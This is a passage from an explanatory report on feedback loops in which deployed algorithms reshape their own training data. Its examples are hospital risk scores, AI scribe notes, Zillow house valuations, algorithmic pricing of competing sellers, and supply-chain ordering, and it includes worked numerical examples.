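They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity at that threshold. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all thresholds from strict to lenient. A useless model's AUPRC is about the same as the death rate, so a figure such as 0.38 can be respectable when deaths are rare.

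| Simulation | Effective intervention rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model, retrained once | 0.05 | 0.82 to 0.74 | 0.38 to 0.32 | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| New mortality model, built after a kidney model | 0.05 | Little change | 0.23 to 0.20 | 0.63 to 0.58 |
| New mortality model, built after a kidney model | 0.5 | 0.86 to 0.83 | 0.23 to 0.16 | 0.63 to 0.54 |

In the retraining simulation, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one, simulated its deployment in the next, and retrained it with the inverted outcomes left in. After one retraining, the fall in specificity means 730 false alarms among 1,000 survivors instead of 560. This loss is at the high end of the published range, which ACP Internist gives as 9% to 39%. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, a loss of 20%, and performance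 levelled off after two or three rounds.

A few inversions did surprisingly large damage, yet raising the rate tenfold, to 0.5, lowered average specificity only a little further, to 0.41. This may be because of how the simulation represented neglect. Whatever the effective intervention rate, it also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model correctly clears 500 of the rest. Neglect then adds five deaths among people who looked safe. A model that must catch 90% of deaths can miss only about ten, and these five use up half of that allowance, so the threshold has to drop and false alarms increase. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining does damage even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

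The second simulation is the chain from a kidney model to a mortality model described at the start of this report. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The kidney model's success removed 18 of those 404 deaths from the data at a rate of 0.05, and 185 at a rate of 0.5. AUROC barely changed, while AUPRC fell by more than a quarter. But AUPRC also falls when deaths become rarer. Losing 185 of 1,074 deaths lowers the death rate by 17%, and if the test data lost deaths in the same proportion, the lower death rate alone could account for about half of the fall in AUPRC.

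The direction of the errors also fits the theory only partly. The retrained mortality model tended to underestimate risk, as a simple account of label inversion would predict, but the new model built after the kidney model tended to overestimate it.

In a real hospital, inversions from several models would add up. Sepsis, pneumonia and kidney injury can all lead to death, and if each condition has its own warning system, each system removes some deaths from the same column of the record.

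Vaid and colleagues also ran the kidney and mortality models side by side. When doctors act on one score, the patient's condition changes, and the other score is then out of date. At an intervention rate of 0.1, this invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions out of 23,053. At a rate of 0.75, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. Effective accuracy, the share of all predictions that were both still valid and correct, fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. HCN's *Unraveling the Unpredictable* gives the published range as a loss of 1% to 28%, which agrees with the preprint. These counts are probably too high for most treatments, because the simulation assumes that any change in care invalidates the other score, even though a change such as stopping one drug may hardly alter a patient's chance of dying.

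Later research has extended the theory and proposed repairs, but it also relies mainly on simulation. Researchers still largely don't know how many inversions a working hospital's records contain.

### Scotland's updated admission score

Scotland's SPARRA score raises the same problem on a national scale. The health service fitted version 3 in 2012, when earlier versions reached less than 30% of the population, so its scores are close to the risk people face when their doctors have no score to act on. Version 3 then influenced the newer records used to fit version 4, so Liley and colleagues could not recover that original risk from them.

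The 50,000 people version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission than version 3's top 50,000 did. Some of that difference may arise because doctors used version 3's rankings to prevent admissions. If version 3 ranked a person highly and a doctor then prevented the admission, the comparison counts that ranking as a mistake.

Suppose a certain condition carries a 30% risk of admission, and version 3's score prompts follow-up that cuts this to 18%. Version 4 then learns the 18% risk. If it replaced version 3, some doctors would see the lower score and stop the follow-up, and the risk would rise back towards 30%. Liley and colleagues argue that doctors would ideally act on the version 3 score before looking at version 4's. They considered this impractical and proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In their tests, the higher score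 was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than version 4 alone.

That precaution is sensible when missing a vulnerable patient is worse than checking on a healthy one. But a patient whose risk has really fallen, perhaps because of a better drug, keeps the score that a 2012 model gives and, when doctors' time is short, may take an appointment that somebody else needs. The health service would also have to keep version 3 running indefinitely, and the builders of version 5 would inherit records that both versions had influenced.

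### Telling successful treatment from a failing model

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) tracks a readmission model in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the final year, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the number predicted. This could mean that care had improved or that the model had become miscalibrated, and the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions was not enough to tell which.

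*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates how misleading such monitoring can become. The researchers left a published model unchanged but assumed that doctors treated some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that the treatment sometimes prevented the bad outcome. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 and its AUPRC fell from 0.36 to 0.00.

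Treatment has prevented most of the bad outcomes among high-scoring patients, so those that remain are mainly the ones the model missed. This produces an AUROC of 0.24, which looks far worse than guessing. A hospital that monitored only the scores and outcomes would conclude that the model was broken, and might switch off a system that was preventing nearly all the bad outcomes it predicted.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model's alerts prevented, then adding them back. For the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, the formula is

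$$\text{PPV} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{C}{P(A)} \qquad\qquad C = e_{\text{post}}\,p_{\text{post}} - e_{\text{pre}}\,p_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $P(D \mid A)$ is the observed rate of bad outcomes among patients with an alert, and $P(A)$ is the share of patients with an alert. $C$ is the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes. It depends on the share of patients treated before and after deployment, $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$, and on how much treatment changes the risk of those who receive it, $e_{\text{pre}}$ and $e_{\text{post}}$.

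Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 deteriorate, so only 20% of the alerts look correct. But since the model arrived, doctors have treated 160 patients instead of 100, and each treatment lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points. The 60 extra treatments therefore prevented about 30 bad outcomes, which brings the corrected figure to 50 correct alerts out of 100.

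In simulations with 100 clinicians and a million patients, the corrected estimates stayed close to the truth. The uncorrected sensitivity and predictive value were off by about 40% and 65% when the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but the simulated data met the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the hospital knows how well the treatment works and that the model changes care only through its alerts. If the hospital in the example believed the treatment lowered risk by 60 points instead of 50, it would put the predictive value at 56%. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital warning systems recalculate their scores throughout a stay.

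### Notes and codes that AI systems write

The models described so far change records by changing what happens to patients. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, can change the record without any change in the patient's condition. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) reports that one large practice group produced more than 2.5 million notes with AI scribes within a year. In a survey cited by the US Government Accountability Office, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or medical coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

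Drafts written by AI scribes contain unusual mistakes. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a Dutch-speaking heart clinic describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. After another patient mentioned past cancer treatment, the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. *Beyond human ears* (2025) puts reported rates of invented content at around 1% to 3%, though studies differ on what they count. Doctors are supposed to correct the draft before signing it, but a plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to spot than an out-of-place phrase like "plant care".

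Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when a language model reads a record that another model has altered. In their example, a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, and the doctor notes that this is unlikely only because the patient asked. An AI tool may then record a recurrence as a possibility that the doctor is actively considering. To imitate this, the researchers added an unsupported possible diagnosis to a note in the records of 300 hospital admissions and asked a model to summarise each stay.

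The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's illness and in 16% when it was not. It almost always kept the wording tentative. Standard measures of summary quality did not change, so a hospital relying on them would not have noticed the problem. A doctor reviewed 24 cases and found that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

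Even at a carry-over rate of 25%, an error may persist because the original note stays in the record. Every later summary can pick up the mistake, and each one that does adds another copy.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding AI-written summaries to a record made later summaries slightly worse. When AI summaries formed half of the record, a model acting as judge rated the later summaries' accuracy about half a point lower on a five-point scale than when the same amount of copied human text was added. All seven models showed some decline, though it was smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. Rewording human notes with AI had no such effect, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. The records predate AI scribes, the errors were artificial, and the tests did not include the strongest commercial models. The rate also ranged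 from 2.5% to 31% across five other models.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI-written records become training data. The researchers trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays, trained the next model only on those reports, and continued for four generations. The models always saw real X-rays, but the rate of false reassurance, in which a report finds nothing acute despite a dangerous abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The number of different words in the reports fell from 8,186 to 94.

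This is a warning about an extreme case and a poor forecast for hospitals, where doctors correct drafts and human-written records remain. Some of He and colleagues' figures also conflict. They report that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the last model found a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. Mixing in real data helped, but a report-writing model trained on one-quarter real text, with a quality filter, still used only 93 different words. As with small languages, a reserve of human-written notes is easier to set aside now than later.

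Changes in billing codes affect more models than changes in notes do, because many models use the codes as labels. UCSF researchers found that doctors who adopted AI scribes billed for 1.81 more units of work a week, with no difference in the share of claims that insurers refused. The analytics firm Trilliant Health found that, at six health systems that use scribes, the share of new-patient visits billed at high intensity rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. That period began well before most doctors had scribes, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise the scribes caused.

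The higher codes may be more accurate. A commentator in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* argues that doctors used to bill for less work than they did, partly because their notes were incomplete. Insurers have contrary evidence. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* describes a rise in maternity cases coded for severe anaemia after bleeding, in which the patients never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The link between this rise and AI is only suggested.

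Either explanation causes trouble for a model that uses the codes. If the new codes are more accurate, a model trained on the old ones will overestimate how sick new patients are. If the new codes exaggerate severity, a model trained on the anaemia cases will learn that severe anaemia usually gets better untreated. The second error resembles a label inversion but is easier to repair, because an auditor can compare the code with the blood tests, whereas no audit can show which of the kidney patients would have died.

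### What to do with the affected patients

The simplest way to retrain a model is to keep every record, which preserves the most data and reflects current patients and treatments. If the new model is used in the same wards and doctors respond to scores exactly as before, it will also predict patients' outcomes correctly. Keeping every record becomes a problem when doctors treat a lower score as a reason to do less.

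The alternatives depend on why some patients received help and others didn't. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar-looking patients, 40% would die without treatment. Doctors treat 500 of the 1,000, which halves those patients' risk. In one version, the doctors treat whichever patients' alerts they happen to get to. In the other, they recognise and treat the sicker half, whose risk without treatment is 60%, compared with 20% for the rest.

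| What the new model learns | Chance decides who gets treatment | The sicker half gets treatment |
|---|---|---|
| True risk without treatment | 40% | 40% |
| Estimate if every record stays in | 30% | 25% |
| Estimate if the treated patients are flagged | 40% untreated, 20% treated | 20% untreated, 30% treated |
| Estimate if the treated patients are dropped | 40% | 20% |

Flagging means adding a feature that records whether doctors acted on an earlier prediction. This solves the problem if the patients they act on are chosen at random. If doctors choose the sicker patients, the flag makes treatment look dangerous, and the model predicts half the true average risk for a new, untreated patient. Ansari and colleagues object to flagging for the same reason. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, models also relied too heavily on the flag and did worse on future patients.

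Dropping the treated patients is easy to explain and works with any kind of model. But it removes the cases that matter most, makes deaths even rarer in the training data, and does worse than doing nothing in the right-hand column. It also requires a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Without one, the hospital would have to drop everyone the old model flagged. In the retraining simulation, flagging and dropping mostly restored AUPRC but not specificity. For the new mortality model, they helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones. HealthDay reported that the published study found no updating approach that works everywhere.

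Reissuing predictions addresses a different problem, which is that scores go out of date when several models run at once. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every relevant score after any change in a patient's care, and they warn against calculating scores in batches every few hours. Recalculating protects current patients but doesn't clean the training data. It also needs new measurements, which cost money and, for outpatients, may have to wait months for the next visit.

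The remaining option is to model treatment explicitly, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. The model estimates survival separately for each course of treatment, such as with and without ECMO, instead of giving a single figure. Doctors need this comparison to decide on treatment, and with it, a patient's poor outlook is no longer a reason to deny the treatment that would improve it.

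A common way to fit such a model is to give more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely for someone in their condition. If only one in ten very sick patients went untreated, that patient counts ten times, to also represent the other nine, whose outcomes without treatment are unknown. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) recommends first writing down the randomised trial one would ideally run, including who would be eligible, what treatment each group would get and when follow-up would start, then imitating it as closely as possible with existing records.

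The method depends on the hospital knowing why doctors chose each treatment. If they acted on something the records don't contain, such as how grey a patient looked, the estimates will be wrong, and nothing in the data will reveal it. The method also fails if doctors treated every very sick patient, because there are then no untreated patients in that group to weight. Data from a randomised trial would avoid both problems, but a trial takes years and the model may be out of date by the end.

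Prediction under intervention is the best choice when a score decides who gets a treatment and the records contain the reasons for most of the doctors' decisions. Keeping every record is reasonable when few people act on the score, and dropping patients is hard to defend unless who got help was close to random. Choosing among these methods requires a log of who saw each prediction and what they did next. Vaid, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, urges health systems to start tracking affected patients promptly. The preprint goes further and recommends that hospitals stop using their models until such tracking is in place. That seems too strict for a warning system that is saving lives, since a hospital can add a log while the system runs.

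A log can't help with patients who all get the same treatment because of the model. For them, the hospital can keep using an estimate from before the model was introduced, as Liley and colleagues proposed for Scotland, or run a trial.

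## Setting prices from data that other pricing systems have moved

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

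Each round multiplied both prices by 1.268, the loop gain, so they doubled about every three rounds. At one round a day, a copy priced at $135 would take about 51 days to reach the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. But *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April, so whoever corrected the price had apparently left the rules running.

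Each rule had a plausible purpose. Shops often undercut a rival by a few cents, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup. But each rule used only the other seller's price, without any cost or sales figures. When two sellers use rules like these, prices climb forever if the product of their multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1.

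The mistake did little harm, since the same page offered used copies from $35.54. When a website overvalues a house and it sells for 5% too much as a result, the error is harder to spot.

### Zillow's estimates and house prices

The US property website Zillow publishes an automated valuation, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. The algorithm relies mainly on recent listing and sale prices of similar homes. Owners and buyers look at the Zestimate when they decide what to ask or offer, so an error can change a home's sale price. That price is then used to calculate the Zestimates of neighbouring homes. Researchers disagree about the effects of this feedback.

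*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* uses Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, which Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) collected roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. A desirable house would have a high Zestimate (Zillow's automated valuation) and a high price even if the Zestimate had no effect on the price, so they used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and most Zestimates suddenly moved. They worked out how each change revalued features such as floor area, then checked whether prices followed. This isolates the Zestimate's effect as long as buyers and sellers did not revalue the same features at the same time.

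Fu and colleagues found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.733%, or by 0.579% when they used only the month or so on either side of each change. Among homes with the same listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by another 0.081%. The sale-price estimate is less certain because it comes from 1,059 sales, and when they left out the June change it fell to 0.054%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

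They put these responses into a simulation of 10,000 similar homes. After 20 quiet weeks, they added a random error to every Zestimate, averaging 20% of the home's value. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Fu and colleagues say prices recovered because each step passes on only part of the error it receives, and because the algorithm averages many homes, so high and low errors partly cancel.

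These simulations test one-off errors, but a lasting error builds up, as it did in the lender's loop. If the whole effect on listing prices carried through to sale prices and then to new Zestimates, the loop gain would be about 0.73. An algorithm that added a new 1% error each time would then end up about 3.7% too high.

Fu and colleagues checked the simulation against real prices using homes that were already on the market when the US government declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. Relative to their listing prices, these homes sold for more than expected in some postal areas and for less in others. If the loop preserved such chance differences, later prices in the two groups of areas should have stayed apart. For homes listed between May and August, listing prices were 4% to 5% higher in the areas where the earlier homes had sold for more than expected, but from September no gap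 was statistically significant. The recovery is clearer for sale prices than for Zestimates, which still differed by an estimated 4% at the end of the year, though the margin of error included zero.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, reached a gloomier conclusion with a mathematical model. In it, an owner's valuation is a weighted average of a private estimate and the algorithm's price, and the weight on the algorithm is the owner's reliance. Zillow measures its accuracy by comparing Zestimates with sale prices, but the sale prices have already moved towards the Zestimates. In a simple case, a home is worth $300,000, its owner knows this, the algorithm says $330,000, and the home sells at the owner's final valuation:

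| Owner's reliance | Sale price | Error the company measures | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% | $304,500 | $25,500 | $30,000 |
| 50% | $315,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 100% | $330,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

When the measured error falls, Zillow displays a narrower range around its estimate, and owners trust the estimate more. In the model, this continues until owners rely on the algorithm completely. Sale prices then match its predictions exactly and no longer depend on what buyers would otherwise have paid.

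The model reaches that extreme because owners take the displayed range at face value and the company never corrects it. Malik and Manzoor's estimate of reliance, also based on changes to the Zestimate algorithm, was only 15%. They did find a hint that the displayed range had been overconfident, or too narrow. When Zillow revised its algorithm in June 2021, the range widened from 22.69% to 24.66% of the home's value, even though the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%. They say this makes their mechanism plausible but does not confirm it.

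The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both conclude that a mistake about a single home fades and that no price bubble follows. Malik and Manzoor are concerned with the scatter of prices around true values and the false confidence that hides it. Fu and colleagues did not design their simulation to measure either.

In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) object that Fu and colleagues assume errors in opposite directions, which eventually cancel, whereas in a seller's market overestimates and underestimates both push prices up. In their model, a home sells at the algorithm's estimate or the owner's own figure, whichever is higher. If the estimate is $20,000 too low, the home sells at its true value, and the algorithm wrongly registers a rise in the location's value. If the estimate is $20,000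 too high, the home sells at the inflated price, and the neighbours raise their own expectations. With equal numbers of high and low errors, the average home sells for $10,000 too much. In their simulated city of about a million houses, prices kept rising, and rose faster when the estimates were less accurate.

The objection misses part of the earlier result. Rises and falls can't cancel out much in a shock that averages 20% upwards, yet that shock still faded because each step weakened it. But Fu and colleagues estimated a single average response to rises and falls, so they can't rule out that owners follow a high Zestimate and ignore a low one. Comparing homes whose Zestimates rose in the 2019 changes with homes whose Zestimates fell would test this directly.

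Even a one-sided response would not by itself make prices rise forever. Silaghi and colleagues also assume that owners fully adopt the algorithm's valuation of their location. This makes the loop gain for that part of the price equal to 1, so earlier errors never fade. With a gain of 0.73, a constant upward push would raise prices to a higher level and keep them there. The measured responses are all below 1, which supports Fu and colleagues' position on runaway prices but still allows a lasting overvaluation of a few percent.

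Zillow's losses from buying and reselling homes don't show that a feedback loop caused its pricing errors. When the company announced in November 2021 that it would stop buying homes for resale, it blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The episode shows that a firm with excellent housing data could not predict prices several months ahead well enough to trade on them. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a buyer whose errors balanced out would still end up with overpriced houses. Zillow went on publishing its Zestimates, so the loop between those valuations and the public continued after it stopped buying.

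### When each firm ignores the other's price

Homeowners choose their own prices after looking at a Zestimate. In online retail, software often chooses the price, and it learns from sales that competitors' prices have affected.

Consider two firms with similar products and no costs. The first firm's sales are

$$q_1 = 10 - 2p_1 + p_2$$

and the second firm's formula is the same with the subscripts swapped. A firm that knew this formula would earn most by charging $(10 + p_2)/4$, so if both firms competed this way they would each charge 3.33. A single owner of both firms would charge 5.

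Now let each firm fit a straight line to its own past prices and sales, without recording its rival's price. The slope it finds is

$$-2 + \frac{\text{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}{\text{Var}(p_1)}$$

The first term is the true effect of the firm's own price. The second is the effect of the rival's price, which the regression wrongly attributes to the firm's own price. When the firm raised its price in the past, its rival usually did too, so the firm lost fewer customers than it would have by raising its price alone. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. If the two prices have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the estimated slope is −1.2.

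The fitted line passes through the average price, $\bar p$, and the average sales, $10 - \bar p$. The most profitable price on that line is

$$p = \frac{10 + 0.2\,\bar p}{2.4}$$

If the correlation stays at 0.8 and both firms start at 3.33, the formula gives 4.44, then 4.54, and settles at 4.55. For a general correlation $\rho$, the same steps lead to a price of $10/(3-\rho)$:

| Correlation between prices | Estimated slope | Price that reproduces itself | Profit per firm |
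|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 |
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 4.55 | 24.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A firm can't detect this mistake by comparing its forecasts with its sales. At a price of 4.55, it expects to sell 5.45 units, and it does. According to its fitted line, cutting the price to 3.64 would lower its profit from 24.8 to 23.8. But if the rival stayed at 4.55, the cut would raise the firm's profit to 26.4.

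### How the prices become correlated

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) lists several ordinary reasons why competitors' prices can move together without coordination. Amazon limits how often software can query and update prices, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at similar times. Pricing services update many clients' prices on the same schedule, and sales events such as Black Friday lead sellers to change prices at the same time.

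In Light and Wang's theory, sellers repeatedly run small price experiments and refit their demand estimates after each batch. When the experiments are correlated and a seller can't see some rivals' prices, the resulting bias in the estimates determines where prices settle. If sellers see only their own prices, positive correlation raises prices above the competitive level. But in one example where small sellers can see a major seller's price but not one another's, prices settle below the competitive level even though all the experiments are positively correlated.

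Baek, Farias and Wu showed in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (May 2026) that correlation can also develop between firms that experiment independently. Their firms try random prices for a while, then stop experimenting. After that, each firm repeatedly fits a line to its whole history of prices and sales and charges the price that looks best.

In the worked example, if both firms experiment around 3, their prices are uncorrelated at first, and each firm's best price is 3.25. Both prices therefore rise above their past averages together. This shared rise in each firm's data makes customers look less sensitive to price, so both firms raise prices again. Baek and colleagues proved that if the initial experiments are very small and the process runs for long enough, prices approach the monopoly level of 5.

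Firms that experiment around 4 instead get a first calculated price of 3.5, so both prices fall together, which also creates correlation. The resulting bias pushes prices back up until they reach their past average, and they stay near 4. Firms that begin at any other price between 3.33 and 5 likewise stay near that price. Oddly, firms that start by charging too little end up with the highest prices.

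Not every starting point leads to high prices. Baek and colleagues' guarantee applies when the firms experiment at similar prices, all above or all below the competitive level. If two firms with the demand formula above picked their average starting prices at random from a band around 3.33, the guarantee would apply at least 37.5% of the time.

They also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston with realistic differences between homes and tenants. They treated the observed rents as the competitive level, which put the monopoly level about 25% higher. After 50 rounds of experiments and 450 of automated pricing, the median rent was above the competitive level for most starting points. In shorter runs, the increase was already visible after five rounds of automated pricing. The simulation shows that the mechanism also works outside a market of two identical firms, but it can't show whether software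 has raised rents in Boston, because it defines actual rents as competitive.

### When prices return to the competitive level

Wu and Zeevi (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. Their sellers face random changes in demand and never stop adding independent random amounts to their prices, although those amounts may shrink over time.

If every seller ignores its rivals and the sellers' random price changes shrink, average prices settle at a level that depends on chance. In simulations where two such sellers experimented equally, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller's prices varied much more than the other's, that seller learned the true effect of its own price, and average prices stayed close to the competitive level. The other seller consistently earned less than it would have with its best possible response.

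Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers will therefore try to out-experiment one another until all of them make random price changes of a constant size. They prove that prices then converge to the competitive level if the experiments are strong enough relative to the effect of rivals' prices. This condition seems stricter than necessary, because prices also converged in 18 simulated settings that violated it by a factor of ten or more. In the worked example, constant experimenting with a standard deviation of 0.2 would cost each firm 0.08 a round, or about 0.4% of its competitive profit.

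Sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand models can shrink their experiments over time and avoid this permanent cost. Wu and Zeevi proved that prices still converge to the competitive level when all sellers do this, and when only some do, under further conditions on how strongly prices interact.

| What sellers do | Where prices settle | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rivals and stop experimenting after a start at similar prices | Above the competitive level, sometimes at monopoly | Baek and colleagues |
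| Ignore rivals and let experiments shrink, while refitting on all past data | A range of levels, depending on chance | Wu and Zeevi |
| Ignore rivals and keep up strong, independent experiments | The competitive level | Wu and Zeevi |
| Fit each batch separately, with independent experiments | The competitive level | Light and Wang |
| Include all rivals' prices and keep experimenting | The competitive level | Wu and Zeevi, Light and Wang |

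The second and fourth rows differ because the sellers use different data. A full history contains all the shared rises and falls from earlier rounds. Within one batch, prices vary only because of the experiments, so nothing biases the slope if the experiments are independent.

Which result describes real markets depends largely on whether firms keep experimenting with prices. Retailers that tested prices once, when they installed their software, resemble the firms in Baek and colleagues' model, while those that run price tests every week are closer to the firms in Wu and Zeevi's.

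Wu and Zeevi conclude that including rivals' prices is every seller's best strategy, but their comparison assumes that sellers who ignore rivals are already losing money on constant experiments. Two firms that experiment little and charge 4.55 each earn 24.8. If one of them learned the true formula, it could cut its price and earn 26.4 until the other followed. Prices would then fall to 3.33, and both would earn 22.2. A firm that foresaw this might prefer not to look for the error, and customers would keep paying the higher price.

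### Pricing models that make the same mistakes

Firms' prices can also be correlated because their models share data or components. This can happen without either model influencing the other, so it is a shared fault rather than an error cascade. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms that use predictions to decide which customers get a discount.

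Suppose two firms each use a model that is right about 80% of customers. A customer who can afford only the discounted price gets no affordable offer when both models are wrong. This happens 4% of the time if the models' errors are independent and 20% if the models are identical. Customers who could pay the full price also lose, because their chance of finding a discount at one or both firms falls from 36% to 20% when the models are identical.

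Jo and colleagues proved that when both firms follow their models, customers are worse off the more correlated the models' errors are. They also found that a firm sometimes does better with a less accurate model that matches its competitor's, particularly when customers switch quickly to a cheaper seller. Under US competition law, acting against one's own apparent interest can count as evidence of an agreement, so Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a firm's choice of a worse but matching model as such evidence.

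### What a firm can do

The most direct correction is to include rivals' prices in the demand model. In the worked example, a regression on both prices recovers the true slopes of −2 and 1. The two booksellers also used each other's prices, but each multiplied the other's price by a constant without estimating demand. A firm that charges $(10 + p_2)/4$ raises its price by a quarter of its rival's increase. If both firms do so, the gain for a full round is about 0.06, compared with 1.268 for the booksellers.

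This correction needs more data when prices move together. At a correlation of 0.8, a firm needs about 2.8 times as many observations to estimate its own slope as precisely as it could with uncorrelated prices, and at a correlation of 1 it can't separate the two effects. Many sellers also can't see every competitor. Light and Wang point out that an Amazon seller may compete with other websites and local shops.

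Independent random price changes help even when a firm can't observe its rivals. Adding them to the price and regressing sales on the full price is inefficient, because they have to outweigh the shared movement in prices. To bring the correlation between the firms' prices down from nearly 1 to 0.1, each firm's independent changes would need about three times the standard deviation of the shared ones. It is better to record the random part of each price separately and regress sales on that part alone, much as Wager and colleagues did to detect feedback in a search engine. The rival's price is unrelated to the random part, so the estimated slope is −2 however closely the two firms' ordinary prices move together.

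With random price changes of 0.2 and sales that vary by about 1 unit for other reasons, about 600 pricing periods would be enough to distinguish a slope of −2 from one of −1.2. That is 25 days for a shop that changes prices every hour. The method fails if the rival's software reacts before the sales come in, or if a pricing service gives both firms the same random changes. A firm that buys its pricing software should therefore ask the vendor to draw separate random numbers for each client and to stagger the clients' price updates.

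Price limits protect against cruder failures, but the type of limit matters. Eisen noted that the booksellers' algorithms had no "sanity check". If bordeebook had limited its increases to 10% a day, its price would still have risen from $135 to $23.7 million, in about 127 days instead of 51. A fixed ceiling of $200 on bordeebook's price would have stopped both sellers, because profnath's rule would have held its price at $199.66. A firm can base such a ceiling on its costs and have a person review any price that reaches it. Even a sensible ceiling would probably miss the price of 4.55 in the worked example, which is only 36% above the competitive level.

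## Ordering stock from demand figures that other algorithms have shaped

Ordering software, like the pricing software in the last section, relies on data that depend on other firms' decisions. A shop can forecast demand from its own sales, but its wholesaler usually sees only the shop's orders, and the factory sees only the wholesaler's. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed the consequences with Pampers nappies. Families bought them at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders varied much more, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied more still. They called this the bullwhip effect, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

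### How forecasting makes orders swing

Under a common ordering rule, a shop sets a stock target by multiplying its forecast of weekly sales by the number of weeks its stock must cover. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on the way, up to that target.

Suppose a shop forecasts from its average sales over the last five weeks, needs two weeks of cover, and normally sells 100 cases a week. One week it sells 110. The forecast rises by 2 cases and the target by 4, so the shop orders 114, which is 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls again, and the shop orders 96. Its wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, and a distributor applies it to the wholesaler's. If each firm sees its customer's order in the week it is sent, their orders differ from the usual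 100 by these amounts:

| | Week of the extra sales | 5 weeks later | 10 weeks later | 15 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop's orders | +14 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wholesaler's orders | +19.6 | −11.2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Distributor's orders | +27.4 | −23.5 | +6.7 | −0.6 |

Each row adds up to 10, so every firm eventually orders the right total. But the factory that supplies the distributor must handle a jump of 27 cases and then a drop of 24, even though customers bought just 10 extra cases on one occasion.

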